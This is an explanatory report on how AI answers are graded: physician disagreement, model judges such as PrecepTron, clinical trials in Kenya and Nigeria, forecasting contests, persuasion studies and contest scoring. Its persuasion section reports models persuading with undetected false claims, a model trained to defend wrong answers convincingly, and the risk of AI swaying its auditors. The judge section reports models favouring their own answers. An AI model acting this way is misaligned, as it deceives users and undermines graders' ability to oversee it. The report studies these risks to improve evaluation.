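HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of health conversations, has the largest set of physicians' verdicts on models' answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one rubric criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

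Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of all verdicts, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If every case had exactly two graders, the observed agreement of 77.5% would give a kappa of about 0.36, well below the German study's.

A few harsh or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreements. Differences in overall leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for another 15.8% of the variation but explained little about where physicians disagreed.

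Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and treat it as inconsistency in the physicians' judgment. But their statistical model has no term for the quality of the answer, so the remainder also includes variation that isn't inconsistency, such as when two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one.

They also found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher than for questions without any uncertainty. Graders might therefore agree more often if test writers supplied the missing facts about the patient, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

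Physicians did not agree more often when they graded within their own specialty. This test was weak because the analysts had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded. Haematologists might still agree about a blood disease when general physicians do not.

Physicians also disagree when no model is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but 48% for atypia, a borderline finding. Some of the disagreement over models' answers may be ordinary clinical disagreement.

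### Frontier models as judges

Buckley and colleagues gave eight models the published rubrics and asked them to score the answers in GRAND-ROUNDS. The table compares physicians with three leading commercial models and an open model, Qwen3-32B, before and after the team trained it on physicians' scores. The trained version is called PrecepTron.

| Task | Physicians with each other | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
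|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management cases | 95% | 71% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Journal case conferences | 92% | 87% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 92% |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 87% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Virtual patients | 77% | 75% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| Unreleased diagnostic cases | 67% | 30% | 28% | 68% | 46% | 61% |

No untrained model matched the physicians on all five tasks. The models also disagreed with one another. On the unreleased diagnostic cases, Gemini awarded an average of 74% of the points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 awarded 59% and Claude 57%. No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences, where it awarded 71% and the physicians 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency patients, where it awarded 82% and the physicians 78%.

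A judge that takes the same number of points off every answer does not change which answer wins, but differences in strictness can distort comparisons between scores from different judges. Most of the Boston experiments made a similar comparison, between new scores for the model and old scores for physicians. The 17-point difference between Gemini and Claude as judges is almost as large as o1-preview's lead over physicians on the same set of cases.

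The column for physicians also sets a harder test than the columns for models, because it compares individual physicians with each other, whereas each model's score is compared with the physicians' settled or average score, which is a steadier target. In the German study, the ten physicians had a mean kappa of 0.612 with one another, but 0.709 when Philipp and colleagues compared each with the majority of the other nine. The best of nine model judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the panel's majority, which is higher than the physicians' agreement with one another but slightly lower than their agreement with the majority. PrecepTron's apparent equality with physicians on three of the five tasks may also be partly due to the steadier target.

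The two studies reached different conclusions about whether models favour their own answers. Buckley and colleagues tested the three commercial models on four tasks and found no systematic preference. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with unrelated models' verdicts on the same answers. Four of the five judges rated their own answers more favourably, by 8 to 16 percentage points. These judges were mostly small or older models, which may explain the difference, but a bias of that size could account for much of a narrow lead.

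Physicians in the German study could also decline to grade an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most closely with the physicians, never declined. A laboratory that relies on either would have no signal from the judge about which verdicts a physician should recheck.

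Agreement can be very high when the criteria are concrete. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items, which covered matters such as factual accuracy and the use of patient records. All the answers came from a single model, GLM-5, and the figure is not corrected for chance. Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no items doesn't guarantee agreement either. HealthBench's physicians also used such items and still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. By one automatic classification, 70% of HealthBench's criteria concern what a good answer should do, and far fewer concern only facts or procedures.

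Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report two further comparisons less favourable to model judges. In one, ratings from more than 400 physicians on real cases differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In the other, the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. A model that physicians would trust to judge factual accuracy may therefore judge safety or treatment poorly.

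### Training a judge on a few scored cases

PrecepTron is an attempt to fix these problems with very little data. Buckley and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, which a hospital can run on one graphics processor without sending patient records to an outside company. They trained it on a fifth of the cases in each task, or on two cases if the task had fewer than ten, which gave 2 to 46 training cases per task. They put all the answers to a case in either the training set or the test set, so the judge was never tested on a case it had trained on.

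Each training example paired the prompt that the judge would later receive with the physicians' final score as the correct output. Because most answers had scored high, the team sorted the examples into the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scale and repeated those in the smaller groups up to five times to make the groups similar in size. Without this step, agreement on the virtual patients hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge had learned to give the most common scores, which were usually right.

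The training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed constant and B and A are two much smaller tables. PrecepTron's corrections have rank 16, which means that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it would contain 25 million numbers, while B and A together would contain only 160,000. The model went through the examples three times and learned a separate correction for each rubric. The team suspects that such a short, restricted course of training keeps the model from memorising its few examples.

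Training raised agreement on all five tasks, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. The largest gain was on the 19-point rubric, where training on only 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61% and kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. However, Gemini reached 68% on this rubric without any training, and physicians' kappa with one another was 0.92. The test used 185 answers to the other four of the set's six cases, which are too few cases to show how the judge would do on a wide range of new ones.

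Putting scored examples into the prompt was much less reliable than training. Five examples lowered the untrained model's agreement on the virtual patients from 76% to 67%, and an automatic search for better prompts lowered it on the management cases from 72% to 63%. Training had mixed results on the emergency patients, where PrecepTron agreed with physicians more often than the untrained model but had a lower kappa (0.60 versus 0.68).

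A larger Chinese study also supports training model judges on physicians' verdicts. For *ClinConsensus*, a test from Alibaba, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two groups of physicians decide whether answers met each of 30 criteria. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 0.777 before training and 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts on other models' answers. GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians, accepting 36.9% of the criteria when the two groups accepted 51.0% and 54.3%. Replacing it with the trained judge changed one of the top three models in the ranking.

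Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to rescore the answers from five published studies and reported that the main findings held. For the Boston emergency patients, they described o1 as on par with the physicians at each stage. That is weaker than the result in *Science*, where o1's lead was significant at the first two stages.

Even if PrecepTron reproduced the original graders' scores exactly, this could not show that the scores were right, because PrecepTron learned how to score from those graders. One of its errors probably came from them. Given the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, GPT-5 suggested three explanations: an overactive thyroid with an irregular heartbeat, and two other heart rhythm disorders. She had a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron gave the list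 full marks. The preprint calls this a borderline judgment and suggests that PrecepTron may have picked up the physicians' leniency.

The method could at least show how much a result depends on the panel. Researchers could train one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then see whether the same model comes out ahead with both. If the two judges disagreed, researchers would still have to find out which panel was right.

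### Credit for the first forty words

With a model judge, researchers can run experiments that no panel of physicians would have time to grade. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 gradually longer openings of each case and had PrecepTron score every answer. They measured the openings in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fifty tokens come to about 40 words, while a typical case conference presents about 1,080 words. The 50 case conferences in this experiment appeared in 2025 or later, after GPT-5's training data ended, so contamination is unlikely to explain the results.

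Given 50 tokens or fewer, GPT-5 received credit on 21 of 50 cases (42%) if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten. It received credit on 7 cases (14%) with three guesses and 6 (12%) with one, so most of its success under the lenient rule depended on having ten guesses. The Boston study's scoring was similarly lenient.

One ten-token opening contained no symptoms, only that the patient was a 19-year-old woman who had been admitted to the hospital. GPT-5's first guess was anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis (an autoimmune disease of the brain) associated with an ovarian tumour, which was essentially correct. Nobody can diagnose that disease from age and sex, but a model that has read many published cases can guess which diagnosis is likely to be published for a young woman. This was one of the quickest successes and isn't typical, but it shows how a list of guesses can earn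 points without the model examining the evidence.

In the unreleased diagnostic cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four test cases from 50 tokens or fewer, although three of its four lists of possible diagnoses left out the patient's disease. For a woman with pernicious anaemia, it suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. The rubric awards points for evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and for sensible next steps, so an orderly discussion of the wrong diseases can score well.

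On the management cases, GPT-5 reached 80% on four of five questions within 50 tokens, and on three of those within ten. The questions often contain the important facts. One was whether to drain fluid from the abdomen and chest of a patient with cirrhosis, and standard advice on cirrhosis covers much of the answer. These results support allenlimd's complaint that such rubrics reward exhaustive answers.

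Some of the high scores may also have arisen because PrecepTron was too generous to well-written answers based on almost no case information. It was trained on answers to complete cases, and on the 19-point rubric it agreed with physicians on only 61% of answers. The preprint argues that leniency cannot account for the whole effect and gives several examples where GPT-5 did name the disease. Physicians would need to grade a sample of the answers to show how much of the leniency came from the rubric and how much from PrecepTron.

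Either way, the experiment raises doubts about what a high score on a complete case means. A doctor has to revise a first impression as results arrive and avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. A single score at the end does not measure this, and Buckley and colleagues recommend that future tests reveal the facts in stages and reward appropriate changes of mind.

Rubrics can also require much more than physicians normally write. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of their cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Across the whole test, the 11 models averaged between 39.6% and 52.1%, even with the stricter GPT-5.1 as judge. The physicians' low score probably reflects how little a busy doctor writes down, compared with what a panel with time to think can list, rather than a lack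 of knowledge.

### Whether agreement falls as models improve

If specialists were losing the ability to tell good answers from better ones, their agreement might fall as the answers improved. No published study appears to have tested this by following the same graders through successive generations of models, but a few studies allow a comparison between stronger and weaker models.

*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest decline. Two physicians used an 18-point scale to grade five models' answers to 180 short cases in English and French.

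| Model | Median score (English, French) | ICC (English, French) |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 9, 8 | 0.82, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 17, 16 | 0.61, 0.56 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 17, 16 | 0.31, 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16, 16 | 0.37, 0.40 |
| o3 | 18, 18 | 0.22, 0.15 |

The strongest model had by far the lowest agreement, but its median score was also the maximum, so this is a ceiling effect. The ICC can drop like this even when the graders are just as careful. Suppose the variance due to graders is always 1. If a weak model's answers vary widely in quality, with a variance of 5, the ICC is 5 / (5 + 1), or 0.83. If a strong model's answers are nearly all excellent, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20. The ICC is lower for the strong model because there is hardly any difference between its answers for graders to detect on that scale.

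The same problem limited GRAND-ROUNDS. It includes scores for the tests a model proposed to order next, but Buckley and colleagues left these scores out of their experiments with judges because so many were high. They also warn against training a judge only on a strong model's answers, since the training data would include few poor ones and the judge would learn little about recognising them. As models improve, suitable poor answers will have to come from older models or people.

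In the German study, physicians agreed on 80.1% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models tested, and on 89.1% of those from Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate. But physicians judged more than 80% of Gemma's answers wrong, which makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, did not clearly decline from weaker to stronger models.

The Chinese results show no such decline. The two groups of physicians agreed well about both GPT-5.2, which had the highest score in the test (macro-F1 of 0.812), and Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the lowest (0.803). They agreed least about Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues found that the hard cases were often plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A model's style may therefore affect agreement between physicians as much as its quality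 does.

HealthBench gives some reason to expect the opposite trend. Its physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern comes from the analysis itself, which measured an answer's quality by how many physicians had passed it. A weaker version remained after Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case in question. Better models could therefore raise agreement on whether an answer is acceptable while making it harder to agree on which of two acceptable answers is better.

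### Are humans the only way?

In 2025, Adam Rodman, Laura Zwaan, Andrew Olson and Arjun Manrai published "When it comes to benchmarks, humans are the only way" in *NEJM AI*. KevinMD's *The promise and perils of AI in health care* made a similar case that summer. It called using AI to judge medical AI circular, because doing so relies on a model's ability to evaluate answers before anyone has shown that such models are safe, and argued that only human experts could supply the ground truth.

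By September 2026, Rodman, Zwaan and Manrai had co-written the PrecepTron preprint with others. It presents a model as a substitute for much of the physicians' grading. Manrai had also written *Medical AI has a measurement problem*, a commentary published in Nature on 28 July 2026. It uses the development of two medical AI assistants to discuss how to evaluate what works while the technology advances quickly. The preprint cites the commentary where it states that researchers have hardly investigated how reliable small panels and simple model judges are.

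The change of position is smaller than the titles suggest. The preprint still describes comparison with a real-world standard as a strength of physician grading, citing the 2025 article. It objects that such grading is slow and expensive, and that nobody has settled which physicians should do it. Under its proposed procedure, at least two physicians score an initial set of 50 to 100 answers, and researchers check the model judge against physicians' scores on other cases before using it. The preprint also says that physician evaluation will remain essential for measuring a system's effect on patients, how it fits into clinical work and how doctors make decisions with it.

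This partly answers the objection about circularity, because the judge's standard comes from people and researchers can test how closely the judge follows them. It does not help if those people cannot recognise a better answer, because a judge trained on their scores would learn the same blind spots and apply them to thousands of answers.

Using such a judge on models much stronger than those the physicians graded is also risky. For *AI Consilium*, six physicians scored reports on 110 difficult cases. All the reports were written by open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bokov and colleagues used those scores to refine the instructions for their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, one criterion at a time. The judge then graded eight models on 190 other cases and ranked GPT-5.6-Sol, whose reports the physicians had not scored, first on every component.

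## Grading by outcome: patients, forecasts and donations

A judge trained on physicians' scores cannot show whether those physicians were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what happens after an answer instead of asking for opinions of it. In medicine, they can randomly give a model to some clinicians and not others, then count how many of each group's patients fail to recover. Nobody involved has to be better at medicine than the model, because counting the patients who came back ill takes much less skill than treating them.

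Grading by outcome works only if the outcome depends on the quality of the answer and happens often enough to measure. Both conditions are hard to meet in primary care, where most patients recover even after mediocre treatment and a few get worse despite excellent treatment.

### Two studies in the same Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and are not physicians. While a clinical officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends each finished part to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

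*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

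The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between two groups, so it is unlikely to explain the result. A preference shared by the whole panel could explain some of it. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end of the study, versus 490), and a physician who sees only the record may mistake fuller notes for better care.

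When two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the same kind of records, the reductions in treatment errors were even larger, at 21.5% and 19.1%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the models may have rated these notes more favorably because a language model had already checked them while the clinicians were writing.

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about two in five answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an imperfect measure. Those who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they came for.

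Four days after that study ended, a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes began in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which *Nature Medicine* accepted for publication in June 2026.

| | 2025 study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
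| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Tool | AI Consult version 2, GPT-4o | AI Consult version 2.0, GPT-4o (May 2025 release) |
| Encouragement to use it | Coaching and personal feedback from March | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The software probably explains little of the difference in results, since Agweyu and colleagues call the earlier tool almost identical to theirs. Coaching may explain more. In the first month of the 2025 study, before the coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, and clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as those who could not see them. After Penda started coaching the clinicians with the tool and telling them how they compared with colleagues, their share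 of visits with an unresolved warning fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

Both studies assigned clinicians at random, and their designs differed mainly in what they measured. The trial counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians from a panel of six then decided independently whether each reported event counted as a failure. The trial still relied partly on expert opinion, but the experts were judging what had happened to a patient, which is usually easier than judging whether a plan was good.

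The same panel reviewed the documentation of 2,000 visits and preferred the work of clinicians with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for their diagnoses and 71% higher for their treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

Chance could easily produce a difference of eight patients. If the true rates were equal, two counts of about 100 would typically differ by around 14 (the square root of their sum). The raw percentages are also misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If patients recover less often at the clinics where the AI group was large, the tool can look harmful in the totals even if it helped within each clinic.

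After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues found 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this wasn't significant either. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial gives no good reason to think the tool made patients worse, and its results are consistent with a modest benefit.

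### Why a rare outcome needs so many patients

The trial was large, but its planners had designed it to detect a very large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. With 2% and 1%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information than a patient chosen independently would. The planners allowed for this by multiplying the number by 1.5. They also expected to lose touch with one patient in ten. With both adjustments, the two groups together need about 7,700 patients, and the trial aimed for 9,000.

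The difference between the rates is squared in the formula, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients.

| Fall in treatment failure | Share of failures prevented | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 1 in 2 | About 7,700 |
| From 2% to 1.5% | 1 in 4 | About 36,000 |
| From 2% to 1.75% | 1 in 8 | About 154,000 |

The last row is close to what we would expect from the 2025 study. Suppose treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and AI Consult prevented 13% of the errors and 13% of the failures. The failure rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%, and a trial with fewer than 10,000 patients would probably be too small to detect that change. The true effect could be even smaller, because some patients fail to recover for reasons clinicians can't control.

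Studies that use physicians' ratings need far fewer patients because the errors physicians look for are common. Without the adjustments for clinicians and lost patients, about 1,500 rated visits would be enough to detect a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%. Detecting the same relative improvement in treatment failure would take more than 90,000 visits. Researchers therefore have a strong practical reason to use ratings, even if they would rather know what happened to the patients.

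Hospital admissions and deaths require less judgment to assess, but they are even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events, and the organisers decided not to extend their trial. By the time a trial that large ended, the clinics would probably be using a different model.

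### Three yardsticks in Nigeria

Patients' records can make care look better than it was, because they leave out whatever the clinician missed or chose not to write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this by having graders see the patients themselves. At two clinics in Kano, community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan.

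The physician graded the health worker's two plans by the next day, in random order and without being told which one the model had influenced. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Academic physicians from a local university and teaching hospital used written notes to grade the plans for 59 patients.

| Yardstick | Patients | Before the model's comments | Change afterwards |
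|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians: plan contains an error | 450 | 64% | 0.9 points lower, not significant |
| Academic physicians: plan contains an error | 59 | 63% | 15.8 points lower, significant |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | 59 | 93% | 3.6 points lower, not significant |
| Laboratory tests: wrong treatment for a tested condition | 1,416 patient-condition pairs | 7.4% | 0.4 points lower, not significant |

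The academic physicians saw a clear improvement, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or none, and the laboratory tests showed no significant improvement in treatment. Abaluck and colleagues chose many of the 59 cases because the on-site physicians expected serious harm from the original plan, so the cases were not typical. Some of the original plans' very bad scores would have been due to chance, so this selection should, if anything, have favoured the revised plans. The on-site physicians' scores still showed no significant improvement.

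A manual review traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic physicians expected greater benefits from this than the on-site physicians did. The academics, who had more training, may have had a better sense of the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment. Finding out which group was right would require following such patients for years.

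After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary tract infection and anaemia tests that did. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three. By the researchers' count, 27 added anaemia tests found one case (3.7%). Screening found anaemia in about 11% of patients, so choosing patients for the extra tests at random would probably have found more cases.

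The health workers said that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they reported model errors for only 0.5%. At Penda, every clinician who had the tool and answered the survey said that it had improved their care. Clinicians' satisfaction is evidently a poor substitute for any of the other measures, since a confident second opinion can feel useful whether or not it improves the plan.

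### Clinicians with a model and a model alone

All three studies tested clinicians with help from a model, not a model working alone, so a null result here does not refute the comparisons in which models named the right diagnosis more often than physicians. Good advice can fail to help a patient if the clinician ignores it, and a model cannot account for a symptom that nobody recorded.

There is evidence of both problems. In the Kenyan trial, the physicians' panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response to the advice justified in just 28.4%.

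In Nigeria, the model suggested almost four changes per patient, and health workers adopted about a third of them. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each suggestion with the on-site physician's own plan. Overall, 53% of the suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those adopted. The health workers therefore picked useful suggestions only slightly more often than they would have by choosing at random. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether clinicians can recognise better advice, but it assumes that the physician's plan was the better one, and health workers have much less training than physicians.

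Some of the model's advice was poor because the health worker's notes were poor. When the researchers replaced the health worker's observations with the physician's, the model's suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's plan.

Penda used GPT-4o, the older of the two models in the Boston emergency experiment, partly because it answered quickly enough to be useful during a visit. A newer model might give better advice, but a trial would still have to show that clinicians act on it and that patients benefit.

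### Forecasts

Forecasting is much better suited to grading by outcome. A forecaster gives a probability that something will happen by a certain date, and after that date anyone can score the forecast, even someone who couldn't have made it. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, also points out that nobody knows the answers at the time of the forecast, so contamination is much less of a concern than with published problems.

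The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, while one who says 90% can expect 0.25.

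A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Tournaments therefore use many questions. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by Metaculus, awards the most points to forecasters whose predictions are closest to the truth for longest. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

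The win came sooner than some evidence had suggested. In February, Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026*, written after the spring Cup, notes that the professional team had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. Parity here meant that the difference was not statistically significant, which does not show that the two are equally good.

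The Cup is an open contest, so its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Metaculus runs a separate series comparing professionals with bots, and in its spring 2026 edition 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. A win by the bots there would be stronger evidence than the Cup results.

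Outcomes also take time to arrive. The Cup covers about four months, while many institutions need forecasts several years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecaster produced an estimate of 7% after about five minutes. Nobody can grade that estimate for 14 years, and the forecaster's response included the caveat that the United States lacks the routine surveillance needed to measure the result.

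Other questions may never be graded. A government might want to know how a policy would affect crime, but if it never adopts the policy, no outcome will show whether the forecast was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Even when the condition is met, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is therefore only indirect evidence of accuracy on the questions that matter most for policy.

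### Donations and persuasive answers

Persuasion can also be graded by what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a text conversation with the model or a canvasser, or a neutral conversation, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

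The advantage did not last, so the measured effect of persuasion, like that of a treatment, depends on the timing of the measurement. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

Donations show that the model persuaded people, but not that what it told them was true. In earlier experiments from the same project, on political issues, AI systems changed opinions more than elite competitive debaters did, largely, it seems, because they said more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

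Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated as true ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

This makes persuasive skill a special problem for graders. Skill at persuasion makes a grader more likely to approve a model's mistakes, whereas skill at diagnosis doesn't, although a grader who is worse at diagnosis than the model may fail to notice them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made a model better at defending wrong answers, and people accepted more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that could influence the people who audit them.

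Knowledge of the subject gave participants only limited protection. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public giving opinions in an online study, and a specialist whose job is to check each claim should be harder to fool.

Graders can reduce the risk by limiting the length of answers and checking claims before reading the argument built on them. In the Boston emergency study, the graders saw only lists of disease names, which left almost no room for persuasion. Graders of a treatment plan or a legal memo can't remove the argument so easily, because they have to grade the reasoning too.

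## Contests with fixed scoring: programming and mathematics

Software grades the entries in programming contests, so a persuasive explanation of why a program should work earns nothing. The organisers run each submitted program on hidden tests, which are inputs the contestants have never seen. The program earns credit only if its outputs are correct and it stays within set limits on time and memory.

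### How a contest scores a program

The time limit rewards efficient methods. Suppose the task is to count the pairs that add up to zero in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A program that tries every pair makes about 20 billion checks, which takes 20 seconds at a billion checks per second. A program that sorts the list first needs only a few million steps. With a limit of two seconds, the first program fails even though its method is correct.

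The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university students, gives each team of three one computer and five hours. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe the scoring at its 2025 World Finals. There were 12 problems, and a team solved one only when a submission passed every hidden test. Penalty time separated teams that had solved the same number. Each solved problem added

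penalty = minutes until the accepted submission + 20 × earlier wrong submissions

The ICPC (2025) scoreboard shows that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) each solved nine problems. The times of MIT's accepted submissions add up to 943 minutes, and nine wrong submissions on those problems added another 180 minutes, for a total of 1,123. USTC's total was 1,128. The five-minute difference put MIT in eighth place with a silver medal and USTC in ninth with a bronze.

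The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, gives partial credit. Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow program can still earn the points for small inputs. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best result on each subtask counts.

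AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, also runs heuristic contests, in which no one expects a perfect answer. The task might be to plan a factory's production. A formula scores each plan, and contestants try to get the highest score they can.

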